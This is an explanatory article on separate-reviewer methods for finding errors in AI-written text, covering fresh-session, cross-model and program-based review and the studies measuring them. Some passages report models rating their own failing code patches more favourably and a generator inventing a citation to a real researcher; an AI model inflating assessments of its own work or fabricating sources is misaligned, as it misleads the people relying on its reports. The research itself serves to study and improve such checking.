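# Separate-reviewer methods for finding errors in AI-generated text

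## What a separate review is and what it looks for

Separate-reviewer methods look for errors in a language model's text by giving the search to something other than the process that wrote it. The reviewer can be the same model in a new session, a different model, a computer program or a person. These methods are in demand because, as Song (2026) observes in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, language models now produce code, documentation and analyses faster than people can check them. Developers therefore increasingly use models for the checking too.

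The generator is the model or process that wrote the text, which can be a memo, a tutorial, a program or a proof. The reviewer is whatever looks for errors in that text. It returns a set of findings, each of which gives the location and description of one reported error. A finding that reports an error where there is none is a false alarm.

### From draft to revision

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a very simple version of the procedure, with four phases. First, a user works with a model in one session until the text is finished. The user then copies out only the final text, leaving behind the rest of the conversation, including instructions, intermediate reasoning and design decisions. Next, the user opens a new session with only the text and a standard review prompt. Finally, the user applies the findings to the text, either in the original session or in another one. Song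 puts a typical writing session at 50,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the review session at about 5,000, so the review uses about a tenth as many tokens as the writing, or fewer.

Song's review prompt has five questions. Are the facts right? Does the text contradict itself? Would it work in the setting it is meant for? Could its readers misunderstand any part? Is anything important missing? For each problem the reviewer must give the location, a description, the type of error, a severity (critical, major or minor) and a suggested fix.

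A separate review produces a list of findings and leaves the text unchanged, so someone still has to decide which findings to accept. This differs from other jobs that researchers give to a second model or a second pass. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) lists studies in which a model revises its own answer, scores several candidate answers, or accepts and rejects them. In the paper's own experiments, a second model reads the whole answer and writes the final one. A rewriting model can replace a correct sentence with a wrong one without anybody noticing, whereas a list of findings leaves the original in place for comparison.

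Some systems divide the review itself between agents. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checker for mathematical solutions in which one agent breaks the solution into parts and proposes possible errors, and another classes each proposal as not real, minor or substantial. The first agent is meant to cover as many possible errors as it can, so the second is needed to filter out false alarms. A human referee works in much the same way, first suspecting a step and then checking whether it is actually wrong.

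Separate review is far older than language models. Programmers read each other's code, scientists referee experiments they did not run, and editors work on manuscripts they did not write. Reviewers have always missed errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to take part and planted nine major errors in reports of medical trials. The reviewers found an average of 2.6. Errors also reach print, and *The present and future of peer review* cites research in which 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals were reported incorrectly.

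### What makes a reviewer separate

"Separate" can refer to the session, to the information the reviewer receives, to the model, or to the kind of instrument. These are easy to confuse because one change to the setup often alters two of them at once.

Take the session first. In self-review the generator checks its text in the conversation that produced it, with everything said there still in its input. In fresh-session review the same model gets the text in a new session without that conversation. Song writes the difference as one between two conditional probabilities. With G for the transcript of the writing session, a fresh-session reviewer works with

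P(findings | text)

and a self-reviewer with

P(findings | text, G).

The model's training and weights are the same in both cases, and only the input differs. A new session has no memory of earlier ones, whether a second or a year has passed, so waiting before the review has no effect. Song therefore rejects the comparison with a writer who puts a draft in a drawer for a week.

Song also treats repetition and role as separate dimensions. Repetition matters because a reviewer that makes a second pass while it can still see its first review is not independent of that review. Role concerns whether the reviewer is subordinate to the generator and might defer to it.

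A reviewer in a new session can still receive the original request, the requirements or the source documents. In Song's experiments, a "sub-agent" reviewer (a helper process with its own session) gets both the text and the request that led to it, while the fresh-session reviewer gets only the text. Without the request, a reviewer has to judge the text by what is on the page and cannot tell whether the text fulfils the request. A reviewer without the sources cannot tell whether the text goes beyond them.

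Cross-model review uses a different model from the one that wrote the text, usually one from another developer, in the hope that it has different blind spots. Song notes that choosing another developer's model doesn't guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. The reviewer also normally works in a separate session, as it always does in Song's experiment, so a comparison with self-review changes both the session and the model.

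Finally, the reviewer need not be a language model. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so its verdict does not depend on how well the argument reads. In AI mathematics, "verified" can mean that a proof checker accepted a result or that a language model reviewed it. Danus and Ansatz, two systems that *Turing Agent* (2026) discusses, accept intermediate claims once a language model has reviewed them, which is not formal proof checking. Programs can also look up every reference in a bibliographic database. This can establish that a cited paper exists, but a person or a language model still has to read the paper to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

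### Three faults in one passage

The easiest errors to describe are plain factual mistakes. One text in Song's experiments was a presentation script that credited MCP, a protocol from the company Anthropic, to its competitor OpenAI. The sentence is false by itself, and one look-up settles the matter. Many errors in reports and analyses are not like this. The following passage is invented, and it contains three of them:

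> Our reviewer finds errors reliably. In 20 memos from one company it caught 18 of 24 planted errors. Its flags can be trusted because they match the true errors, and we know which errors are true because the reviewer flagged them. All reports were not checked by a second person.

Even if all the numbers are correct, "Our reviewer finds errors reliably" overstates the evidence, which covers 20 memos from one company and shows that the reviewer missed a quarter of the errors in them. The sentence about flags is circular: the flags deserve trust because they match the true errors, and the errors count as true because of the flags. The last sentence is ambiguous, because it can mean that no report had a second check or only that some reports went without one.

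Each of these sentences can look sound until a reader compares it with something else: its evidence, its reasons, or its other possible readings.

An overstrong claim is one whose wording is stronger or wider than its evidence supports. In the invented passage, "reliably" is too strong for 18 out of 24, and "errors", with no limit on the kind of text, is too wide for one company's memos. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of exaggeration in machine-learning papers, grades claims as well-stated, partially overstated or overstated. The researchers point out that such claims are rarely false outright, so they assess whether a claim's strength and scope are in proportion to the methods and results in the same paper, rather than whether the claim is true. A reviewer could check the invented passage in the same way using only the passage itself, since its second sentence is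 the only evidence for its first.

A circular justification is a chain of reasons in which a statement ends up supporting itself. Philosophers class it as a fallacy, and the working definition of a fallacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* is an argument that seems better than it really is. The shortest circles repeat the conclusion in other words. In an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, someone argues that free speech benefits the State because it serves the interest of the Community. Longer circles go through more than one inference. In Descartes's example, we should believe the Bible because it is the word of God, and we should believe that God exists because the Bible says so. The flags and the true errors in the memo passage have this same form.

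Circular arguments are hard for a reviewer to catch because their logic is valid. Any statement follows from itself, so checking each inference in turn finds no error. Checking for contradictions also fails, because two statements that support each other are consistent. The defect is that nothing outside the circle supports the claims, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an epistemic fault (one in the grounds for belief) rather than a logical one. In the memo case, a list of errors that somebody drew up without looking at the flags would fix the problem.

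Ambiguous scope is wording that leaves open which cases a statement covers. "All reports were not checked" has the same pattern as the proverb "All that glitters is not gold", which LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities* analyses. The word "all" and the word "not" can each govern the other:

- for every report x, nobody gave x a second check;
- it is not the case that, for every report x, somebody gave x a second check.

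If a second person checked 19 reports out of 20, the second reading is true and the first is false. Many English speakers notice no ambiguity in the proverb, partly because only one reading fits what everyone knows about gold. With the reports, both readings are believable, so background knowledge doesn't settle which one is meant. The first, stronger reading does occur in natural English. LibreTexts gives examples such as "All social features are not working", where the writer meant that none of them worked.

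Linguists would distinguish this ambiguity from wording that has one meaning but omits a detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains that someone with three sisters who announces a visit to "one of my sisters" has said nothing ambiguous. The listener still does not know which city the visit is to. The word "errors" in the invented passage also omits a detail, since it could cover spelling, arithmetic, reasoning or all three. A reviewer has reason to report both problems, because either one leaves the reader unable to tell which cases the statement covers. The author can fix an ambiguity by choosing between the two readings and an omission by adding the missing detail.

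Song's five questions cover some of these faults better than others. The question about misunderstanding should lead a reviewer to flag the sentence on unchecked reports. No question directly covers whether a claim goes beyond its evidence or whether a reason depends on its own conclusion. A reviewer might still report such faults, perhaps under accuracy, but without a specific instruction to do so.

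### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a text contains 10 known errors. A reviewer returns 8 findings, and 4 of them are correct, each pointing to a different error. Recall is the share of the known errors that the reviewer found, 4 of 10, or 40%. Precision is the share of its findings that are real errors, 4 of 8, or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%.

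Precision and recall are both necessary because either one alone is easy to inflate. A reviewer that flags every sentence has a recall of 100%, but if only 10 of the text's 200 sentences contain an error, its precision is 5%. The ordinary average of the two figures would be a misleadingly high 52.5%, while F1, their harmonic mean, is below 10%. The Stanford NLP Group justifies using the harmonic mean for search engines in the same way, because it stays close to the smaller number when the two are far apart. Accuracy, the share of sentences that the reviewer classifies correctly, can overrate a reviewer that flags too little. A reviewer that flagged nothing in this text would be right about 190 of the 200 sentences.

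F1 weights recall and precision equally, but users may care more about one than the other. The Stanford NLP Group contrasts web searchers, who want every result on the first page to be relevant, with paralegals, who tolerate many irrelevant documents in order to miss very few relevant ones. Someone reviewing a safety report is presumably closer to the paralegal, while someone with an hour to tidy a newsletter is closer to the web searcher.

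The invented passage supports a claim about precision, "Its flags can be trusted", with a figure for recall. Catching 18 of 24 planted errors is a recall of 75%, but readers can't calculate precision because the passage never gives the total number of flags. If 18 of 20 flags were correct, precision would be 90%. If 18 of 90 were correct, precision would be 20%, and recall would still be 75%.

Published precision and F1 figures depend on how findings are counted and averaged. If the list of known errors contains only those that testers planted, a genuine error that nobody planted counts as a false alarm when a reviewer finds it, which lowers precision. Song scores findings this way and acknowledges the consequence. Song also calculates precision, recall and F1 for each review session and then averages each over the sessions, so the average F1 is not the harmonic mean of average precision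 and average recall. For example, if one review has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, and another has the reverse, precision and recall both average 60%, but the average F1 is 33%.

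## Which errors a model misses in its own text, and why

A separate reviewer is worth using only if it would catch errors that self-review misses. Early research found little benefit from self-review. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, report that when Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to correct their own reasoning, accuracy often failed to improve or even fell. According to Song, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which prompted models had corrected themselves from their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

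Most of that research could not distinguish whether a model left an error uncorrected because it lacked the knowledge to recognize it or because it had that knowledge and didn't use it. A new session with the same model can help only in the second case.

Finding an error and fixing it also seem to be different skills. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), three models tried to correct their own errors without outside help. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but fixed only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. A DeepSeek model, the most accurate of the three at 94%, fixed the smallest share (16.7%), though its few errors were presumably on its hardest problems.

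### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model misses an error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. The same error is placed either in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. The model continues its turn in the first case and replies to the user in the second. In Tsui's example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. The model ends its own turn without correcting the error, but when the user makes the same error, it explains that the answer is 2.

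The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 planted a reasoning error, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had really made. The score compares accuracy in the two conditions, where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

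Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the proportional drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's, and sets it to 0 if the model never recovers from the user's version. On the school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was the user's and 65.5% when it was in the model's own turn, a blind spot of 1 − 0.655/0.974 ≈ 0.328, or about 33%. On the trivial questions, the figures were 99.7% and 42.7%, a blind spot of 57%, so the model corrected errors in its own turn less often even though they were easier.

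Claude Sonnet 4 was a side test. The main experiment covered 14 open models that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first, and their blind spot averaged 64.5%. Their mean accuracy was as follows:

| Problems | Error in own turn | Error in own turn, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
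| Harder maths | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Models vary widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be high even for a model that recovers from few errors in either turn. On the harder maths, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 18.1% of the errors in the user's turn and 2.0% of those in its own, which gives a blind spot of 89%.

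For the middle column of the table, Tsui added the word "Wait" directly after the planted error in the model's own turn. This shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This is strong evidence that the models had the knowledge they needed to correct the errors. The case for using "Wait" to review text is weaker, because every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

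This test also differs from self-review, because it measures whether a model stops to correct itself while it is still writing, without being asked to check anything. An error in the user's message has a different label from one in the model's turn, and the model starts a new turn after it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences, and limits the conclusion to conversational role rather than authorship.

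### Errors the models made themselves

A planted error is often one that the model would not have made, which may make it easier to recognise. Tsui therefore also collected maths and factual errors that three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected. Tsui then showed each model its own errors in a user's message, as if someone else had made them, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because the test includes only errors the models had left uncorrected, so their accuracy in their own turn is zero by construction.

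Changing where the error appeared led the models to catch at most about a tenth of their natural errors, compared with most of the planted ones. Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, and warns that the 64.5% figure is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The lower figures are more relevant for deciding whether a separate session is worthwhile, but they are only a rough guide because they come from small models that were not told to look for errors.

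### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often revise it as they go. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they did better when the error was in their own turn. Qwen3-14B can run with or without this reasoning. Averaged over the three sets of problems, it recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own turn without reasoning and 84.3% with it. When "Wait" was added without reasoning, it recovered from 86.8%.

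When reasoning models work on problems without planted errors, they rarely correct themselves after reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. They marked every point where a model reached a possible answer, then looked at what it did next. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

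Many of those confirmations were of correct answers, so the 2% is not the share of wrong answers that the models corrected. But the passages after the first answer also raised final accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while taking up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model. Larger gains were possible, because the models typically get 20% to 70% of problems wrong on the hardest of the benchmarks.

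The two studies may be consistent if reasoning models readily catch errors inserted into their working from outside but rarely re-examine conclusions they reached through their own reasoning. Nobody has tested this directly. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so it is also unclear how far the results apply to current models.

### Why the errors survive

Tsui's main explanation is that models see few corrections during training. People who write example answers for models write polished ones that don't include a mistake and its correction. Tsui counted words that often mark a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", in several training datasets. The typical example had none in ordinary instruction data, but 30 in one large set of reasoning data and 170 in another.

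A training experiment supports this account. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not about maths, yet the model improved on maths, which suggests that it had learned a general habit. On school maths, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's. The blind spot is measured by comparing these two accuracies, so the second change also reduced it, but most of the reduction came from the first.

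Kang and colleagues found much less benefit for natural errors. They trained two models on solutions that continued past the first answer either once or six times. Training on the longer solutions raised final accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but only 0.3 points came from better correction after the first answer. The rest came from better first answers. The training solutions mostly reconfirmed an answer that was already right, so they may have given the models little practice in correcting a wrong one.

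The role label on a text, by itself, also affects whether a model catches an error in it. Chen and colleagues came closer to real self-review than Tsui, because they instructed the model to audit its reasoning. They planted a wrong intermediate claim in the model's recorded thoughts and, in some conditions, repeated it word for word as a user's message, the output of a tool or a note in system memory. They measured how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements raised that rate significantly, and the best one added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Each combination had at most 30 problems. The gains in ordinary use are likely to be smaller, because the researchers kept only problems on which the model had failed to correct the error unprompted.

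Repeating the claim inside the model's own thoughts added only 6.7 points, so repetition alone can't account for the effect. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B identified 16.7% of the wrong claims when given only the audit instruction. Adding a general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered this to 3.3%, while putting the claim in system memory raised it to 70%.

Final answers hardly improved in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because the models often silently worked out the right answer but left the wrong claim uncorrected. This does little harm if the user only wants the answer to a sum, but it is a failure in a review because the error never appears in the list of findings.

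Tsui found a trace of the role label in the internal activity of two small models. Tsui measured how a model's activity differed when an error was in its own turn rather than the user's, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on school maths, this raised accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, still well below the 65.2% the model reached on the user's errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the internal activity in the same direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

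A model may also miss its own errors because it anchors on answers it has already given. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between two latitudes for a city and then chose again. In the second round, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place, and in most conditions it also received advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation, so fewer changes are not necessarily worse. The experiment shows that a model is more likely to keep an earlier answer when it can see it, but the task was a choice between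 two numbers, and the result may not carry over to a report with hundreds of claims.

A model might also favour its own text. This bias is hard to establish from preferences alone, because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that W.-L. Chen and others (2025) addressed this by using questions with checkable answers, and found that self-preference caused disproportionate problems when the model was wrong.

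Khullar and colleagues kept the text the same but changed where it appeared. Models wrote patches (changes to code) for real software problems, and automated tests determined which patches worked. The models then rated the patches for correctness. The probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new context, 0.92 when the model rated it in a follow-up to the conversation that produced it, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. The ratings rose mostly for failing patches, even though the patches themselves were no better.

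The effect largely disappeared when one model rated another's patch, even if the patch appeared in the rater's own turn. This does not fit easily with the two experiments on planted errors, where models left errors in outside text uncorrected once the text was in their own turn. The difference may come from the task, since the planted errors were in unfinished work that the model was about to continue, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of a finished patch.

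There is less evidence that models miss errors because they agree with the user. It is plausible that a model would be less likely to report that an argument is circular after a user has spent an hour developing it with the model. Chen and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues (2026), in which most instruction-trained models trusted statements from the user over statements from the assistant. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice too much weight, but that advice was presented as coming from another model. Self-Correction Bench provides some evidence against the idea, since models corrected most of the errors that appeared in a user's message. Those errors were in sums and simple facts, though, and a model may treat a user's opinions or conclusions differently.

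Some errors come from false beliefs, which a new session does not remove. A model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty can write that year in a report and then approve it in every new session. In Tsui's test on natural errors, models missed about nine out of ten even when the errors appeared to come from the user. Missing knowledge could explain many of those misses, but the test doesn't show how many, so it is hard to say how common such errors are. Catching them takes something the generator lacked, such as the source document or a reviewer with different knowledge.

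### Two audits of research papers

Two recent papers describe errors that a separate audit caught after the process that wrote or analysed the work had missed them. Neither case included a second check of the same material by the original process, so the cases illustrate the types of error involved but can't show how much more the separate audit caught than self-review would have.

*Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a staged workflow for AI tools, which Calboreanu also used to write the paper. The generator produced a 5,316-word first draft in about 45 minutes. A separate audit stage then checked the numbers against the data, the text against its plan and the references against their sources, and included two broader critiques. It returned twelve findings, three of them critical.

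One critical finding was an invented attribution. The draft credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the claim that practitioners iterate three to five times, but the cited source does not contain that claim. The generator had written a plausible citation without checking it. Another was the headline claim of "80%+ first-pass quality", which did not state what had this quality or how it was measured. The generator copied the phrase from the project's working data, where it was acceptable shorthand, into a paper whose readers could not tell what it meant. The published version defines its figures as the share of outputs the author accepted, which was 110 of 200 (55%) at the first attempt and 183 (91.5%) once revisions are included.

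Calboreanu also reports that the generators' self-assessments never overlapped with the auditors' findings across the wider project. That would be striking evidence for separate review, but one person coded their own work, and there was no controlled comparison.

The second case comes from an experiment. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) studied how a test's design changes a model's apparent honesty, using a text adventure in which one model played with a limited budget and another narrated. After a trial run, the lead analyst read only part of the record and concluded that the control condition was clean. But the narrator had drifted there too, making the budget sound more depleted than it was. A model of the same family, auditing every turn in a separate session, found the drift, and the project repaired its detection program before the main games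 began.

The audit found the drift by checking the record, and it read more of the record than the analyst had. The analyst might therefore have found the same drift without a separate session, by rereading the record in full. Bronder also warns that two sessions of one model family share assumptions and may miss the same things, so the project had GLM-5.2, a model from another family, repeat two of the headline analyses.

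## What the reviewer sees and which model it is

A fair comparison of separate review with self-review requires texts with known errors and several kinds of reviewer. Song built such a test and used it in a series of experiments, first with one model in different sessions and later with reviewers from other developers.

### The texts and the scoring

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, nearly all about software: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each text, 150 in total: one false fact, one internal contradiction, one failure to allow for the setting where people will use the text, one passage that readers could misunderstand, and one important omission. The false fact in a program that counts business days, for example, is that Saturday is a working day.

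A program matches findings to planted errors by scoring each finding against the record of an error. A finding gets 3 points for naming the exact line or 1 point for a line within five of it, up to 4 points for sharing keywords with the record, and 1 point for the right error type. A score of 2 or more counts as a match, so a reviewer gets credit for naming the right line even if it describes a different problem there. The program can also miss a correct finding, because most of the keywords are Korean and some reviewers wrote in English. Song did not check the matches by hand.

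The scores therefore cover one generator, one language and one subject area, and the generator planted the errors itself. A reviewer with an F1 of 30% on these texts could do much better or much worse on an English policy report. The differences between reviewers are more useful than the scores, but they also depend on these texts and this matching program.

### A new session with the same model

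Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the texts in four ways: by self-review, by a second self-review in the same conversation, in a fresh session, and as a sub-agent that also saw the original request. Song ran each kind of review three times on all 30 texts, with these F1 scores:

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
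| Self-review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% |
| New session with the request (sub-agent) | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Fresh-session review scored 1.5 points higher than a single self-review, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). Only the second self-review was significantly worse than fresh-session review.

The first version of the fresh-session paper made the stronger claim that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. That claim rested on significance tests of run 1 alone, where the fresh session scored 11.5 points higher than self-review. Self-review scored higher in run 2, and in run 3 the fresh session scored below both the sub-agent and the second self-review.

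Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third self-review run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output, and excluded the run. It was the lowest-scoring self-review run, so removing it raised the self-review average from 24.5% to 27.1%. The p-value for the comparison with the fresh session, before correction for multiple tests, rose from 0.021 to 0.26. Song withdrew the wider claim in the second version of the paper. The remaining records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output either, and Song describes them as unverified.

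The results by type of error are just as close. The fresh session found 48% of the false facts, 37% of the contradictions, 19% of the misleading passages, 19% of the omissions and 13% of the errors about the setting. Self-review's rates were all within 6 percentage points of these.

The two kinds of review also found largely the same errors. Song measured overlap as the number of errors both reviews found, divided by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 59.9% between a fresh session and a self-review, and 52.2% between two fresh sessions. If the original conversation had kept the model from noticing particular errors, a review without that conversation should have found noticeably different ones.

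This effect is weaker than the blind spot in Tsui's experiments might suggest, but Song's prompt told the model to look for errors, and Tsui's models had no such instruction. The fresh session may also have a real advantage that Song's data don't show. In run 1, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English and most of the others in Korean, so the matching program may have given the fresh session too little credit. The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the self-reviewer could see the original request.

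The one significant result may partly reflect the prompt for the second self-review, which told the model that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. A reviewer that follows this instruction leaves out errors it has already reported, which can lower recall. Recall was 22.7%, against 28.3% for a single self-review, and precision fell from 26.2% to 21.0%. The result is a good reason not to ask a model to "check again" in the same conversation, but a much weaker reason to prefer a fresh session to a single self-review.

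### With and without the original request

The original request might distract a reviewer from the text itself, if the reviewer merely ticks off the requirements. Song tested this with Claude and with three models from other developers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The F1 scores were:

| Reviewer, in a new session | Text and request | Text only |
|---|---|---|
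| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

Claude's difference is not significant, and Song did not test the other three differences. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is especially uncertain. Fourteen cross-model reviews crashed or produced unreadable output, eight of them from Flash working without the request, and Song left them out of the averages. If they are counted as reviews with no findings, Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9.

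GPT-5.4's averages were nearly identical with and without the request, but its F1 on programs was higher with the request (37.2% versus 29.8%), and its F1 on presentation scripts was lower (15.4% versus 25.8%). This may be because a request for a program usually specifies what the program has to do, which gives the reviewer something to test, while a request for a talk may offer much less. With only ten texts of each kind, the pattern could also be chance.

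Giving a reviewer the requirements can lead it to reject good work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether programs met a written description, and the models often concluded that correct programs did not. More elaborate prompts could make this worse. Song's outside reviewers did not show this problem, since all three had slightly higher precision when they saw the request. However, their recall was lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 24.9% with the request and 29.3% without it.

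A generator can also give the reviewer its own account of what it did and why. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides on coding agents, advises against this because the explanation would anchor the reviewer. The slides recommend giving the reviewer the acceptance criteria, a record of the change and read-only access to the files, so that it knows what the change should achieve without seeing the generator's reasons for believing it succeeded. They report no experiment testing this advice.

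*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that such remarks matter. Models searched code for security flaws after reading different statements about it. When told the code was safe or unsafe, most models shifted towards that verdict, although one GPT model consistently shifted the other way. The framing of the code had a stronger effect. Every model reported fewer flaws under a positive framing and more under one that stressed violations. False alarms rose and fell along with recall, while precision stayed between about 49% and 55%. The statements therefore changed how readily the models reported flaws but had little effect on how well they distinguished flawed code from sound code.

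### Earlier findings and further rounds

A second reviewer could filter out the first one's false alarms, but it may simply agree. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot with three of the 30 texts. One Claude session produced 15 findings, a second saw each finding with its reasoning and judged whether it was right, and a third made the final decision. The second session confirmed all 15 findings and the third accepted them, so F1 stayed at 32.9%.

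Song attributes this to deference. The pilot can't establish that, because no session judged the same passages without seeing the earlier conclusions, and some findings may have correctly identified defects that nobody had planted. The cause makes little difference to the user, since the two extra sessions removed nothing.

Song also tested whether further rounds improve a review, for example after the reviewer has asked the author questions and read the answers. A single review reached an F1 of 37.6%, while the four versions with a second round reached between 26.3% and 30.3%. In the question-and-answer version, recall rose by about 8 percentage points, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per text, which cut precision from 30% to 20%. In a smaller pilot with ten texts, a third round lowered F1 again.

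Song offers two explanations. A reviewer that has already reported the errors it can see is under pressure to report something more, and one that has read an exchange with the author starts to criticise the exchange instead of the text.

In the version that scored 26.3%, the second reviewer had no record of the first review, and the score pools everything that both reviewers reported. The pooled list had 18.4 findings per text, twice as many as a single review, so it included the false alarms of both. When Song instead kept only findings that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews, F1 rose slightly, to 39.3%. Repeating a review in new sessions may therefore be worthwhile if the user keeps only the findings that recur, though this also discards any error found in only one review.

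The repeated-round experiment had no self-review condition, so its figures do not include the self-review run that Song later excluded. Its baseline is still a reason for caution. The single review scored 37.6%, far above the corrected average of 28.6% for fresh sessions and close to the 37.2% of the exceptional run 1. Song had modified the matching program in the meantime, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but an unusually good baseline would make any second round look worse than it is. In the cross-model paper, Song declines to rely on the conclusions of the earlier preprints. Song also summarises the repeated-round result there as a rise in false alarms "without improving recall", although the original report gives an 8-point rise in recall.

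None of this evidence covers rounds that check how the generator answered earlier findings. In the scheme that UT Austin teaches, the generator must answer every finding by fixing it, disputing it with evidence, investigating it or, for minor points, acknowledging it. In the next round the reviewer checks those answers, and having a specific task should make it less likely to invent new complaints. If a serious disagreement remains after a fixed number of rounds, a person decides.

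### A reviewer from another developer

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any reviewer in Song's experiment, at 32.3%, against 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. The difference is not significant, and neither is the difference when both saw only the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude's self-review. GPT-5.4 led Flash by 8.3 points, more than twice its lead over Claude in a fresh session, so the choice of outside model seems to matter a good deal.

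A different model looks more useful when two reviews are combined. In run 1, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%. The mixed pair's lead of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0.

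GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude sessions combined, so it is fairer to compare the mixed pair (one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review) with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 texts where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the mixed pair's benefit could come from including GPT-5.4, and the data are too few to tell whether Claude adds anything that a second GPT-5.4 review would not.

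The figure of 85 is also near the top of the experiment's results. Claude's fresh sessions found 56 errors in run 1 but only 37 and 29 in the other runs. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions found 30.0% to 42.7%. These figures measure only recall, and a user who combines two reviews also has to deal with the false alarms from both.

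Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors and missed 65. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share found only to 58.0%. Song could count the missed errors only because they had been planted. A user with an ordinary text would have to estimate the number.

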